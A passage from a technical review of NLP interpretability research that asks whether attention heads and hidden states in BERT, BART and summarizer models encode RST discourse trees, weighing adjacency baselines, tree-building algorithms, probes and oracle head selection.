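A head could score well just by linking neighbours, so Xiao and colleagues separated attachments between adjacent EDUs from the rest. On GUM, 40.0% of the leading head's attachments were between neighbours, compared with 53.3% in the human trees. They take this as a sign that the attention reflects more than local position. This is weak evidence on its own, because a random tree for a long document would link even fewer neighbours. The share of longer attachments that are correct would be a better test.

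Xiao and colleagues do not give that figure, but it follows from the ones they do give. Of the head's correct attachments on GUM, 78.0% were between neighbours. Combined with its UAS of 34.53%, and assuming that all the percentages pool the documents in the same way, this gives the following for every 1,000 attachments:

| Attachment | In the head's trees | Of these, correct | In the human trees |
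|---|---|---|---|
| Between neighbours | 400 | 269 | 533 |
| Between EDUs further apart | 600 | 76 | 467 |

The head's links between neighbouring EDUs are right about 67% of the time, compared with about 13% for its links between EDUs further apart. It finds roughly half of the neighbouring links in the human trees and a sixth of the others.

Thirteen per cent is still far better than chance. In a GUM document of average length, a parent picked at random from the non-adjacent EDUs would be right about one time in a hundred. However, "further apart" includes EDUs only two places away, and human-annotated trees contain many short links, so a rule that preferred nearby EDUs would probably beat chance as well. Xiao and colleagues do not break the results down by distance, so it is unclear how many of the 76 correct attachments span more than a few clauses.

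The shape of the trees also suggests that the head does worse at the level of the whole document. On GUM, its trees averaged 43 levels, against 12 for the human ones. The gap was smaller for the short repair instructions, at 14 levels against 8. The head's trees branched much like the human ones on GUM, with an average branch width of 2.1 against 2.0, and 54% of EDUs without dependents against 51%. But they contain long chains of dependencies, so an EDU that annotators attach close to the root can end up dozens of steps below it. Forcing the algorithm to complete each sentence first made the trees slightly deeper, at 45 levels. Xiao and colleagues suspect that the summarization task may be responsible, but they did not test this.

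Most of the head's success therefore comes from links between adjacent clauses. These links are real discourse relations, but the head is weakest on the longer links that a tree needs to describe a whole document.

### Random starts and training time

Xiao and colleagues trained the 48-head model five times from different random weights. In each run, one head clearly outperformed the others on all the treebanks. Its position changed from run to run, although it was often in the second layer. The layer averages also varied a good deal. On GUM, the second layer averaged 13.2% across the five runs, with a standard deviation of 3.3 points.

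This is roughly what one would expect if concentration comes from training. The eight heads in a layer have the same design and receive the same input, so before training they differ only in their random weights. Any head whose starting weights happen to suit the task slightly better can come to perform it. A head's number within its layer is therefore not comparable across separately trained models. The layer number may be more comparable, because later layers work on the output of earlier ones. Researchers can compare exact head positions only between models that share starting weights, as the fine-tuned versions of BERT do.

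They also scored the heads at several points during training, from the untrained model up to 23,000 steps. As the summaries improved, the best trees came closer to the human ones, and the gap between the top-scoring head and the rest widened. The tree-building algorithm stayed the same throughout, so the improvement in the trees must have come from changes in the attention.

This is stronger evidence than any single score for the view that a few heads hold the structure, because it is hard to argue that the leading head was an accident of the algorithm or the starting weights. It does not show what the head learned, though. A summarizer that gradually learned to relate each clause to its neighbours would produce the same rising curve, since about half of the attachments in human annotations are between neighbours.

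### From one head to a "fixed subset"

Huber and Carenini applied the method to BERT and BART the following year. They report that discourse structures are "consistently captured in a fixed subset of self-attention heads", and no longer describe one head as holding most of the structure. They acknowledge that the best head varies among fine-tuned versions of a model, and that several heads in each model score about equally well. On GUM, the heads that produced good constituency trees were mostly in the higher layers, while good dependency trees came from heads throughout the model.

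Several things may explain the difference. The summarizers' heads related only whole EDUs, whereas BERT's heads also process grammar and word meaning. The summarizers were also trained on a single task that depends on judging importance, while BERT and BART had general-purpose pretraining.

Huber and Carenini suggest that BART's larger number of heads may be "diluting" its discourse information, which could help explain why BERT mostly scored higher. The summarizers' results do not fit this idea very well. On GUM, the best head of the 48-head model scored 34.5%, while the better head of the two-head model trained on the same articles scored 19.5%. The larger model was also deeper, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the number of heads, but one of its heads still produced better trees than either head of the smaller model.

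The 2022 study also makes the earlier result look weaker than it was. Huber and Carenini's two summarizer baselines have UAS scores of 15.8% and 12.6% on GUM, identical to the decimal to those Xiao and colleagues obtained by applying the Eisner algorithm to the averaged attention of a whole layer. BERT's best single head scores 45.2%, 29 points above the better baseline, but that baseline averages eight heads. BERT's lead over the summarizer's own best head is about 11 points, although the tree-building algorithm and the version of GUM differ.

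Studies that intervene inside models also tend to find small groups of components rather than a single one. Miao and Kan (2025), in *Discursive Circuits*, recovered GPT-2's handling of discourse relations with about 0.2% of the model, and *For What Reason?* (2026) describes a stable set of connections for causation and antithesis. Both papers concern predicting text after a given relation or connective, not document trees, so they make the idea of a small subset more plausible but don't test it for RST.

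The wider claim is also harder to refute. The claim that one head in 48 should clearly beat the others is a definite prediction. Huber and Carenini don't specify how large their subset is or what score a head needs to belong to it, and almost any uneven set of scores will contain a group of heads that do better than the rest. Their claim that the subset is fixed is easier to test, because it implies that the same heads should keep yielding good trees after the model has learned a new task.

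## The view that the trees mostly reflect text order and the tree-building algorithm

A head could yield fairly good trees without having learned anything about discourse. Writers usually put related clauses next to each other, the algorithm turns any numbers into a well-formed tree, and human annotators have already marked where the units begin and end. Sceptics can also cite an earlier network that seemed to learn document structure through its attention, most of which disappeared when other researchers examined it.

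### A network that had to build trees

Liu and Lapata (2017), in *Learning Structured Text Representations*, designed a document classifier whose attention weights had to describe a tree. The network turns each sentence into a vector and computes a score *f*<sub>ij</sub> for sentence *i* as the parent of sentence *j*, along with a score *r*<sub>i</sub> for sentence *i* as the root. A softmax would normalise these scores separately for each sentence. Liu and Lapata instead gave every possible dependency tree *T* a weight,

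$$w(T) = \exp(r_{\mathrm{root}(T)}) \prod_{(i \rightarrow j) \in T} \exp(f_{ij})$$

and made the attention between two sentences equal to the probability of the arc that links them:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\sum_{T \ni (i \rightarrow j)} w(T)}{\sum_{T} w(T)}$$

A text of 23 sentences has about 10<sup>30</sup> such trees, so no computer could list them all. The matrix-tree theorem gives both sums from a single matrix inversion. Every step is differentiable, so the network can learn the scores from the document labels, without annotated trees. The network doesn't select a single tree during training. Liu and Lapata extracted the highest-scoring tree afterwards with the Chu-Liu-Edmonds algorithm.

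The network predicted Yelp ratings with 68.6% accuracy when it used this attention at both the word and sentence levels, compared with 67.7% for ordinary attention and 66.7% for none. On votes in US congressional debates, accuracy was 76.5%, 75.3% and 73.7%, respectively. The document trees were shallow, with average heights between 1.5 and 3.6, which Liu and Lapata attributed mainly to short documents with simple structures. They judged the trees "meaningful" from a few examples. They did not compare the trees with a discourse parser's output because the trees linked whole sentences instead of EDUs.

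Ferracane, Durrett and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Discourse in Structured Text Representations*, tested the network more thoroughly. They fixed a bug in the code, made information flow from children to parents, and trained each version four times from different random weights. To the Yelp and debate data they added three tasks that should depend more on discourse. Two involved telling very good science journalism from typical examples, once with the topics matched and once without. The third was to recognise the original order of the sentences in a *Wall Street Journal* article. These are their averages over the four runs:

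| Task | Accuracy with document-level tree attention | Accuracy without it | Tree height | Vacuous trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp rating | 68.2 | 68.1 | 2.0 | 73% |
| Debate vote | 77.8 | 81.4 | 2.8 | 38% |
| Writing quality | 82.7 | 82.8 | 2.9 | 42% |
| Writing quality, topics matched | 81.1 | 79.3 | 4.0 | 14% |
| Sentence order | 94.8 | 95.1 | 2.3 | 100% |

A tree is "vacuous" in their sense if its root is one of the first two or last two sentences and every other sentence attaches directly to that root. Such a tree picks out one sentence but doesn't show how the others relate to each other. The document-level attention improved accuracy on only one task and reduced it on the debates. The original code gave similar results, so the bug did not cause them.

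Ferracane and colleagues then looked for words that were unusually common in the root sentences. In Yelp reviews these included "star", "rating" and "underwhelmed", and in the debates "oppose", "republican" and "majority". Reviewers often give their verdict in the first or last sentence, where speakers also often state their position. The network had apparently learned to find the sentence that revealed the label it had to predict. For writing quality without matched topics, the words included "silicon", "venture" and "mp3", which suggests that the network was using subject matter instead of quality.

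Changes to the network produced deeper trees. On the topic-matched task, the most successful variant kept its accuracy at 81.7%, raised the average height to 9.6 and reduced vacuous trees to 3%. RST trees from an automatic parser had an average height of 25 on the same articles. The parser's links spanned 6% of an article on average, compared with 35% for the network's. Parser errors are unlikely to explain a gap this large.

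The failure does not directly apply to BERT or the later summarizers, whose attention did not have to form a tree during training. Xiao and colleagues checked their leading head for vacuous trees, counting only those rooted in one of the first two EDUs. They found 3% on RST-DT, compared with 2% among the human trees, and none on GUM. But this check would miss some trivial trees, such as a plain chain of 57 EDUs, because only one EDU attaches to the root. A preference for nearby text would produce such a chain.

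### What a positional head would score

About 53% of the human attachments in both RST-DT and GUM join neighbouring EDUs, and the share rises to 60% in the home-repair instructions. A head can therefore score well by attending to nearby text, as some of BERT's heads mostly do. In 1,000 Wikipedia passages, Clark and colleagues found that four of BERT's 144 heads put more than half of their attention on the previous token, and five others put more than half on the next one. *Telling BERT's full story* (2020) found that heads in the first layers draw more on earlier tokens than on later ones. Three heads in the second layer give later tokens almost no attention.

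If a head has every token in the museum text give all its attention to the token before it, only the first token of an EDU attends to anything outside that EDU. The word "because" attends to "early", which fills one of the 24 cells in the block from EDU 2 to EDU 1, so the score is 1/24, or 0.042. Likewise, the score from EDU 3 to EDU 2 is 1/30, and the score from EDU 4 to EDU 3 is 1/40. All other scores between EDUs are zero.

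With EDU 1 as the root, the Eisner algorithm returns the chain 1 → 2 → 3 → 4, which gets two of the three attachments right. If CKY halves only the two averages at each join, the best constituency tree is ((1 2) (3 4)), which scores 0.038, while the next-best tree scores 0.033. The best tree matches the human brackets exactly, even though this head uses no information about museums, heating or refunds.

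That success comes partly from the averaging. When attention crosses a boundary at only one point, that link raises the average most if the blocks on either side are small, so the algorithm tends to make many small pairs. It would always group four EDUs with equal links between neighbours into two pairs. This tendency helps because human trees also join many small neighbouring units.

Real heads are less extreme than this one, and a positional head is not necessarily one of the best for discourse. Still, Huber and Carenini found that the dependency trees from BERT and BART resembled the chain more than any of the other trees they compared, as a sceptic would expect.

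### What the algorithm supplies

Research on sentence grammar shows how much a tree-building algorithm can affect the results. Dyer, Melis and Blunsom (2019), in *A Critical Analysis of Biased Parsers in Unsupervised Parsing*, examined a method that scores each word and repeatedly splits the sentence at the word with the highest score. One version of the method puts that word in the right part, and its mirror image puts it in the left. Applied to the second layer of the same trained language model, the two versions scored 45.1 and 35.1 on F1, a measure of matching phrases. The higher-scoring version favours trees that branch to the right, as English ones mostly do, so ten points depended on a choice that had nothing to do with the model. The method also cannot produce some trees, including one of the 14 possible for a five-word sentence.

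Li, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *On the Branching Bias of Syntax Extracted from Pre-trained Language Models*, fed random scores to several such algorithms. Random trees scored 18.3 on English. From random input, one algorithm produced trees that scored 26.1, but only 15.4 when the word order was reversed, which shows a bias towards right-branching trees. Another algorithm's trees scored about 21.4 in both directions, and the researchers suspect it favours balanced trees.

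CKY and Eisner can build any tree without crossing links, so they avoid the worst of these problems, but they still raise the scores of trees built from random numbers. Xiao and colleagues ran CKY on random matrices, without using a model, and the resulting trees scored 58.6 on RST Parseval on RST-DT. That is equivalent to 17.2% on the original measure, nearly twice the 9% that right-branching trees get.

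The tree-building algorithm cannot explain why heads score differently, because it treats them all alike. In the smallest summarizer trained on CNN and Daily Mail articles, one head scored 23.7% with the Eisner algorithm and the other scored 4.8%, well below the 11.2% for random matrices. That difference must come from the heads' attention, but it is not yet evidence of discourse knowledge, because one head may attend to neighbours while the other attends to something else.

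### Boundaries from the annotators

All these extraction methods start from EDUs that people have marked by hand. An annotator has already decided, for example, that "because the heating had failed" is a separate unit, so the algorithm only has to arrange the units into a tree.

The versions of CKY that must finish each sentence first also receive the sentence boundaries. Xiao and colleagues describe this constraint as plausible because most sentences in the treebanks form complete subtrees. The effect on RST Parseval was much larger than the effect of training. The ranges below cover the first two layers of all six summarizers, with the attention of all heads in a layer averaged:

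| Treebank | Random | Trained | Random, with sentence boundaries | Trained, with sentence boundaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RST-DT | 58.6 | 59.7–63.2 | 74.1 | 74.3–76.7 |
| Instruction-DT | 59.5 | 59.8–61.4 | 70.5 | 70.0–71.4 |
| GUM | 57.5 | 57.7–60.2 | 71.5 | 71.6–72.7 |

On RST-DT, requiring trees to respect sentence boundaries raises the score of trees built from random numbers by 15.5 points. Training adds another 0.2 to 2.6 points, or 0.5 to 2.6 if only the three summarizers in the main results are counted. On the repair instructions, some trained layers score lower than random numbers under the same constraint.

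Simple counting explains most of this. An average RST-DT article has about 57 EDUs in 22.5 sentences, or 2.5 EDUs per sentence. If every sentence must form a complete subtree, about 34 of the 56 joins in the tree fall inside sentences. A sentence with two EDUs allows only one tree, and one with three allows two, so a tree built from random numbers will often get these joins right. The joins between sentences remain harder.

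RST Parseval understates the gain from training because it halves every difference between scores. On the original Parseval measure, random matrices score 17% without sentence boundaries and 48% with them, while the best trained layer scores 53%. This five-point gain is modest but not negligible. A single good head might also score higher than its layer's average.

Dependency trees are harder to explain on this view. On RST-DT with Chu-Liu-Edmonds, the first layer of the smallest CNN and Daily Mail summarizer scored 21.6% without sentence boundaries, against 1.7% for random matrices. When both were given sentence boundaries, the scores were 29.3% and 18.7%. The boundaries therefore cut the summarizer's advantage roughly in half, from 19.9 points to 10.6. A preference for nearby sentences might explain the rest.

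BERT's heads did not receive sentence boundaries in this way, but they can detect most of them from punctuation. Clark and colleagues found that heads in the deep layers often attend to full stops and commas. General knowledge of how texts are laid out can also help a parser considerably. *Unsupervised Discourse Constituency Parsing Using Viterbi EM* (Nishida and Nakayama, 2020) trained a parser without annotated trees, starting from trees based on prior knowledge of text structure. The parser matched or beat fully supervised ones, but it also learned from the texts themselves, so the result does not show how much the starting trees contributed.

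### Adjacency as evidence

One reply is that adjacency is a real feature of discourse. Writers place a reason beside the claim it supports because readers will look for it there. A model that relates each clause to its neighbour has learned a useful regularity, and a discourse parser that ignored it would perform badly. On this view, subtracting everything adjacency can explain also removes part of what the model has correctly learned.

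This reply is right about whether the trees are informative, but it doesn't support the stronger claim that a head represents the structure of a particular text. A head that links every clause to the previous one does so regardless of what the text says. In the museum text, it links the broken heating to the closure and, just as readily, the refunds to the broken heating. Human annotators attach the refunds to the closure, two EDUs back. To represent the discourse, a head has to attend less to the previous clause in cases like this and more to the correct parent.

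A good control would therefore preserve how a head's attention varies with the distance between tokens but remove its response to content. For each head, researchers could replace every attention weight between tokens with that head's average weight for tokens the same distance apart, measured on other documents, then average these weights into EDU scores and build trees exactly as before. Working with tokens preserves the effect of EDU length, which a control based on whole EDUs would miss. Researchers should also test both the real and the distance-only matrices with sentence boundaries supplied, so that detecting full stops doesn't improve a head's score.

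Other controls are narrower. Huber and Carenini used an untrained network, which controls for the algorithm but not for any preference for neighbours that the model learned in training. Li, Liu and colleagues trained models on reversed English. With an extraction method free of directional bias, BERT scored 24.9 on normal text and 25.2 on reversed text, against 18.3 for random vectors, so some grammatical signal remained. However, reversing a text keeps neighbours adjacent, so this test can detect a bias towards left or right but not towards nearby text.

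*Are Pre-trained Language Models Aware of Phrases?* (2020), which studies grammar, adds a right-branching bias to the scores by hand and checks whether the trees improve. If they don't, the model probably had that bias already. Researchers could test discourse trees in the same way by adding a bonus for neighbouring EDUs.

The distance-only control remains the most direct test, especially on the 47% of EDUs whose human-annotated parent is not a neighbour. On these EDUs, the real matrix should do no better than the distance-only one if the sceptics are right, but should have its largest advantage if the head responds to discourse.

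## The view that discourse information is spread through the hidden states

The argument that discourse structure is concentrated in a few heads and the sceptical argument against it are both based on attention matrices. The third view is based on the hidden states, the token vectors that pass from layer to layer.

### What attention weights leave out

In BERT-base, each hidden state has 768 numbers, and every layer updates them. By layer eight, the vector for "refunds" in the museum text can combine contributions from dozens of heads.

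The attention weights don't show what information those heads copied. If "refunds" attends strongly to "closed", the head might be copying the information that the museum let its visitors down, which would help to identify a Volitional Result. It might also be copying only the information that "closed" is a past-tense verb.

Information can also arrive indirectly. One layer might copy something about the closing into the vector for "failed", and the next might copy it from there to "refunds". Each matrix would then link only neighbouring EDUs and yield a chain, even though the vector for "refunds" would contain information from two EDUs back.

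To find out what the vectors contain, researchers usually train a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property from them while the model stays unchanged.

### Features of whole documents

In *Examining the rhetorical capacities of neural language models*, Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2020) ran an automatic RST parser on film reviews and kept 40,833 of them. They summarised each review's parse tree in 24 numbers: how often each of 18 relations occurred, four measures of the tree's depth and branching, and the mean and variance of EDU length. Their probe reduced each token's vector to ten numbers, combined these into one small table per review, and predicted the 24 features from the table.

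The six models tested had 12 layers each. In BERT and its close relatives, the features were about equally easy to predict from most layers, but somewhat harder to predict from the first and last. This even spread is the most direct evidence for the third view, since earlier studies had found grammatical information mainly in the middle layers. The relation counts were harder to predict than tree shape or EDU length.

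The baselines make the result less impressive. Zhu and colleagues scaled the features so that always guessing the average would give an error of about 1. When they replaced the model with a fixed random vector for each word, the error was 0.72. Word identity and text length alone therefore account for over a quarter of the variation, probably because longer reviews have more relations and deeper trees. Their table gives a larger error for guessing the average, 6,799 for the tree features, but this matches the variance of the unscaled features, so it can't be compared with the probes' errors. Most BERT layers beat the random vectors, but GPT-2 did worse than them when its layers were averaged.

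These features also capture little of the structure of any particular tree. A vector could show that a review contains three contrasts without showing which clauses contrast. The parser was trained on news articles and made visible mistakes on the reviews, so the probe was partly learning to predict the parser's errors.

### Relations between two given spans

Human annotations give a cleaner test. Koto, Lau and Baldwin (2021), in *Discourse Probing of Pretrained Language Models*, applied seven discourse tasks to seven models. For two of the tasks, the probe received a pair of spans that annotators had joined in RST-DT and had to predict which was the nucleus, or which of 18 relation classes held between them. These are the accuracies for four of the models:

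| Model | Relation, layer 1 | Relation, best layer | Nuclearity, layer 1 | Nuclearity, best layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 38% | 65% (layers 7–9) | 62% | 81% (layer 8) |
| RoBERTa | 55% | 61% (layers 6–10) | 72% | 79% (layers 5, 6 and 9) |
| BART | 55% | 62% (layers 5, 6, 9 and 10) | 73% | 80% (layers 6 and 10) |
| GPT-2 | 55% | 60% (layer 7) | 72% | 77% (layers 6 and 8) |

Elaboration makes up 37% of the relations, and the nucleus comes first in 61% of the pairs. BERT's first layer does no better than always guessing these most common labels, but its middle layers do much better. Relation labels can therefore be partly read from the hidden states, which no tree built from an attention matrix could show.

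The method of reading the vectors may explain much of BERT's steep rise, which weakens the rise as evidence that discourse is located in the middle layers. For BERT, Koto and colleagues used only the vector of a special token at the start of the input, which has had little chance to gather information by layer one. For RoBERTa, BART and GPT-2, they averaged the vectors of all the tokens in each span, and accuracy was already 55% in the first layer and then rose by only five to seven points. Those curves are nearly flat, as the third view predicts, but they also suggest that much of the information comes from individual words. Attribution accounts for 14% of the relations, and words like "said" often mark it.

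*How Does Pretraining Improve Discourse-Aware Translation?* (2023) supports this suspicion. It probed BERT, BART and GPT-2, and accuracy stayed below 60% in every layer. The models captured discourse poorly when there were no connective words. In the museum text, such a probe should identify the cause marked by "because" more easily than the unmarked link between the closing and the refunds. The best layer was the ninth for BERT and BART but the first for GPT-2, whereas Koto and colleagues found GPT-2's best layers in the middle. Claims about which layer holds the most discourse information thus depend heavily on the probe and the task.

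Koto and colleagues conclude that BART captures discourse well only in its encoder (layers 1 to 6 in the small version they used). Their relation scores don't support this, because the best encoder and decoder layers both score 62%. The encoder and decoder differ most clearly in finding EDU boundaries, where the encoder reaches an F1 of 0.89 and the decoder no more than 0.47.

Labelling relations with a probe is also easier than building a discourse tree, because the annotators have already decided which spans belong together. A probe that can label a known link may not be able to find that link in a whole document. When the models had to put three to seven shuffled sentences back in order, the rank correlation with the true order reached only about 0.4, and it fell as the number of sentences grew.

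### Trees from masked text

It is possible to build trees from hidden states without training a probe. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Perturbed Masking*, measured how much each EDU affects BERT's representation of every other EDU. They hide all the tokens of EDU *i* and average the vectors that BERT produces in their place. They then hide EDU *j* as well and see how far that average moves:

$$f(i,j) = \left\lVert h_i(D \setminus \{i\}) - h_i(D \setminus \{i,j\}) \right\rVert$$

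Here *D* is the document, the backslash means that the listed EDUs are hidden, and *h*<sub>i</sub> is the average vector at the position of EDU *i*. If also hiding "The museum closed early" greatly changes the vector BERT produces in place of the hidden "Visitors were given refunds", the two EDUs get a high score. Repeating this for every pair gives a table with one row and one column per EDU, which goes into the Eisner or Chu-Liu-Edmonds algorithm as before.

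This score reflects everything between input and output, including all the heads, the values they copy and the other steps in each layer. If discourse structure were spread too widely for any one attention matrix to show it, this method might be expected to recover more of it. Wu and colleagues tested it on SciDTB, a collection of scientific abstracts with human-annotated dependency trees:

| Method | UAS | Correct when parent is adjacent | Correct with one EDU between | Correct with two EDUs between |
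|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT with Eisner | 34.2 | 61.6 | 7.3 | 7.6 |
| BERT with Chu-Liu-Edmonds | 34.4 | 63.8 | 3.3 | 3.5 |
| Untrained BERT | 6.3 | 20.4 | 7.5 | 3.5 |
| Chain baseline | 41.5 | 79.5 | – | – |

Training raises the score by 28 points. But the trees are still worse than a plain chain, and nearly all of their advantage over an untrained model is in links between neighbours. The one exception is links with five EDUs in between, where the Eisner algorithm got 12.8% right and the untrained model got none. On grammar, the same method beat the best chain, by 41.7 to 35.0.

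Wu and colleagues reasonably regard their scores as a lower bound on what BERT has learned. The distance between two vectors gives equal weight to every kind of change, so a shift in topic or vocabulary could hide a smaller change in discourse. The method also uses only BERT's final output, although the probes find more discourse information in the middle layers. Still, theirs is the only one of these studies that builds document trees from hidden states, and it gives the third view little support beyond adjacent clauses.

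### Newer and multilingual models

Recent work has moved from BERT to much larger decoders. In *Probing LLMs for Multilingual Discourse Generalization Through a Unified Label Set*, Eichin, Liu and colleagues (2025) mapped the labels of several discourse theories, including RST, onto 17 shared classes. They tested 23 models on over 224,000 annotated relations in 13 languages.

Their probes use attention weights rather than hidden states. For each head, they took the highest weight within the first span, within the second, and between the two, and gave the probe these three numbers for all heads in all layers. They argue that information can move between token positions in such a model only through attention, so any prediction that relies on discourse must involve attention.

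The best probe, on the 35-billion-parameter Aya-23, reached 58.2%. A smaller multilingual model fine-tuned on all the data reached 47.9%, but separate versions for each dataset averaged 65.7%. The Aya-23 probe scored 53.7% when it used only the attention weights between the two spans, so the weights within each span, which a tree-building algorithm ignores, also helped to identify the relation.

Probe accuracy rose quickly through the early layers and levelled off around layers 10 to 15. The probes did well on contrasts and purposes but poorly on explanations and evaluations, and they often confused elaboration with explanation or background. A probe trained only on English still reached 49% on Spanish and 45.3% on French, which suggests it had learned more than the cue words of one language.

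This result shows that attention weights contain information about relation labels, so the information isn't confined to the hidden states. But the probe combined every head in the model, so its success doesn't imply that a few heads would have been enough.

*For What Reason?* (2026) examined the output of each head, rather than the weights or the hidden states. The models had to choose "able" or "unable" in sentences such as "The museum had spare heaters, so it was ___ to stay open." In LLaMA-3-8B, probes at the word "so" or "yet" predicted the answer best from heads in layers 8 to 16, although two heads in layer 3 were almost perfect. At the end of the input, most heads after layer 11 gave high accuracy, so the answer was widely available by then, as the third view would predict. However, the study used only 130 training items and 30 test items, and in the simplest sentences "so" or "yet"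 alone determines the answer.

Models can also label relations directly. In *RAG-RST*, Sediqin and Argamon (2026) gave a large language model pairs of EDUs without any examples, and it reached an F1 of 0.794 for nuclearity and 0.738 for relations. Adding annotated examples to the prompt raised these scores to 0.846 and 0.788. Sediqin and Argamon argue that the boundary between relations such as Elaboration and Background is partly a convention among annotators, which a model can't learn from ordinary text alone.

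### Has the probe learned the task itself?

A trained probe might succeed because it has learned the task from its own training data. To check for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, so that "museum", for example, might always count as an adverb. No language model could have learned these labels in pretraining, so the probe has to memorise them. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the random one.

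On ELMo, a language model from before BERT, a linear probe identified real parts of speech with 97.2% accuracy and random ones with 71.2%. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The two probes are almost equally accurate on real parts of speech, but the first has a selectivity of 26.0 points and the second only 4.5. The control can also reverse a comparison between layers. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 points against 31.4). The small differences between layers in Koto and colleagues' results could be just as misleading.

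Selectivity remains a standard check and is presented as one in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research. However, *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a task with random labels rewards pure memorisation and doesn't resemble language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that scored 74.48% on random labels, although other tests suggested that the probe could learn very little by itself. Some of that accuracy must have come from the model, whose vectors make it easy to tell words apart. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) offers an alternative that measures how compactly a probe can encode the labels given the vectors, so a property that is hard to extract gets a worse score.

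The original control is hard to apply to discourse. Pairs of spans hardly ever repeat, so even a powerful probe that memorised random labels for whole pairs would fail on new ones. A better control might assign a random label to each possible opening word of the second span, so that every pair whose second span opens with "because" gets label 7, for example. The probe's accuracy on this task would show how well it can do by memorising cue words.

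Defenders of probing can reply that the same probe scores very differently on different vectors. Koto and colleagues' probe gained 27 points between BERT's first layer and its best, and the probe's capacity can't explain that gain. A probe also has to learn the annotators' conventions from somewhere, and doing so doesn't invalidate its results. This reply is persuasive for large differences, but it doesn't show that the model had computed the relation, because later layers may just make the relevant words easier for the probe to detect.

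### Choosing a head is also a form of fitting

Building a tree from an attention matrix avoids the problem of a trained probe, because the CKY and Eisner algorithms have no parameters to train. Huber and Carenini contrast their method with the supervised probes of Zhu and Koto for this reason, and point out that it can also produce trees for new documents.

But researchers still use annotations when they pick the best head. This involves far less fitting than training a probe: choosing one of 144 heads takes only about as much information as seven yes-or-no answers, while Zhu and colleagues' probe has roughly 10,000 adjustable numbers. It can still inflate a score if researchers choose and test the head on the same few documents. Per-head probes have this problem too. LLaMA-3-8B has 1,024 heads, and if each one's answers to 30 two-way questions were random, about eight heads would be expected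 to get 22 or more right. Chance could easily produce some moderately good heads this way, though not near-perfect ones.

### Where the two views conflict

Much of the evidence for the two views is compatible, because the extraction studies try to identify which EDUs belong together, whereas most of the probes are given related EDUs and predict the relation between them. A few heads could link related EDUs while later steps compute the relation and store it in the hidden states.

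A flat curve across layers also does not show that many heads contributed the discourse information. Each layer adds to the vectors it receives, so information that one head adds in layer five can remain readable through layer twelve. Conversely, a head that yields a good tree in layer nine may be responding to information that earlier layers had already spread across the text.

The views do conflict over what would happen if the best heads were disabled. If discourse information depends on a few heads, disabling them should make relations much harder to read from the later hidden states, especially where there is no connective. Disabling the same number of other heads in the same layers should do much less damage. If the information is widely spread, disabling either set should do little damage, and about the same amount.

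## Do the trees from BERT and BART beat simple baselines?

Disabling the best heads would reveal little about discourse if a simple rule could produce trees as good as theirs. The main evidence comes from Huber and Carenini, who compared the trees from nine models with human ones. Two of the models were pretrained BERT and BART. Four were versions of BERT fine-tuned on film reviews (IMDB and SST-2), Yelp reviews and natural language inference (MNLI). The other three were versions of BART fine-tuned to summarize news (CNN and Daily Mail, and XSUM) or to answer questions about Wikipedia articles (SQuAD).

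Together, these models have 1,488 heads, and each head yields a constituency tree and a dependency tree for each of the 38 RST-DT and 20 GUM test documents. For each model, Huber and Carenini mainly report the scores of the oracle head, the one that does best on the test documents. Finding that head requires the annotations a parser is supposed to predict, so they present these scores as an upper bound. An appendix shows how much the scores drop when they choose the head on a separate validation set of similar size.

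### Constituency trees

These are the Span scores on the original Parseval measure:

| Source of the trees | RST-DT | GUM |
|---|---|---|
| Right-branching rule | 9.3 | 9.4 |
| Untrained BERT, oracle head | 25.5 | 23.2 |
| Untrained BART, oracle head | 25.3 | 23.2 |
| Pretrained BERT, oracle head | 35.7 | 33.0 |
| Fine-tuned BERT (four models), oracle heads | 34.7–35.5 | 32.4–33.0 |
| Pretrained BART, oracle head | 39.1 | 31.8 |
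| Fine-tuned BART (three models), oracle heads | 40.1–40.9 | 31.3–32.7 |
| Supervised parser from 2017 | 72.0 | 58.6 |

Right-branching trees are a very weak baseline on RST-DT. Even the worst head of the untrained BERT scores 21.7, more than twice as much. BERT's oracle head finds almost four times as many human spans as right-branching trees do, but an untrained network already provides 16 of the 26 points between them. The untrained network is therefore the more informative comparison, and training adds about 10 points over it for BERT and 14 for BART.

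Huber and Carenini do not explain why untrained networks do so well, but the tree-building algorithm may be the reason. A transformer with random starting weights tends to spread its attention fairly evenly. Suppose every EDU in the museum text gives a weight of 0.25 to each of the four EDUs, including itself. Under the CKY formula as printed, each single EDU scores 1.00 and each neighbouring pair 1.25. The balanced tree ((1 2) (3 4)) then scores 1.50, against 1.44 for the right-branching tree. Completely even attention produces balanced trees, which contain many small spans, as human trees do. If the algorithm instead halves only the two averages, all trees tie and the result depends on how the program breaks ties.

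The gain from training is too large to be luck. Counts in *Worth Their Weights?* (Gessler and Zeldes, 2026) imply that the 38 test articles contain 2,308 joins, so the ten-point gain is about 235 joins, or six per article. The standard error of BERT's score would be about one point if every join were independent, but it is larger because joins in the same article depend on one another. Picking the best of 144 heads doesn't explain the gain either. It adds only about two points for the untrained BERT, whose heads average 23.4, and the untrained score of 25.5 already includes those points.

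The gain also holds when heads are chosen realistically, using the validation documents. The trained models then score between 33.1 and 40.9 on RST-DT and between 29.0 and 32.6 on GUM. Even the lowest scores beat the best untrained head, by 7.6 points on RST-DT and 5.8 on GUM. Training clearly makes the constituency trees more like human ones.

It is less clear that the models had to learn discourse structure to achieve this. *MEGA RST Discourse Treebanks with Structure and Nuclearity* (2020), by the same researchers, reports a much stronger rule that builds a right-branching tree within each sentence and then joins the sentences in another right-branching tree. This rule scores 48.7 on RST-DT, and its left-branching counterpart scores 41.2. Both beat every BERT and BART head, but the 2022 comparison includes only the versions that ignore sentences.

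This comparison is somewhat unfair to the heads, because the rule is given the sentence boundaries, while a head has to detect them from punctuation. The rule also reflects human knowledge of how writers organise news. *Unsupervised Learning of Discourse Structures using a Tree Autoencoder* (2020) counts branching baselines as a kind of linguistic supervision for this reason. It adds that the usual way of making human-annotated trees binary favours right-branching trees.

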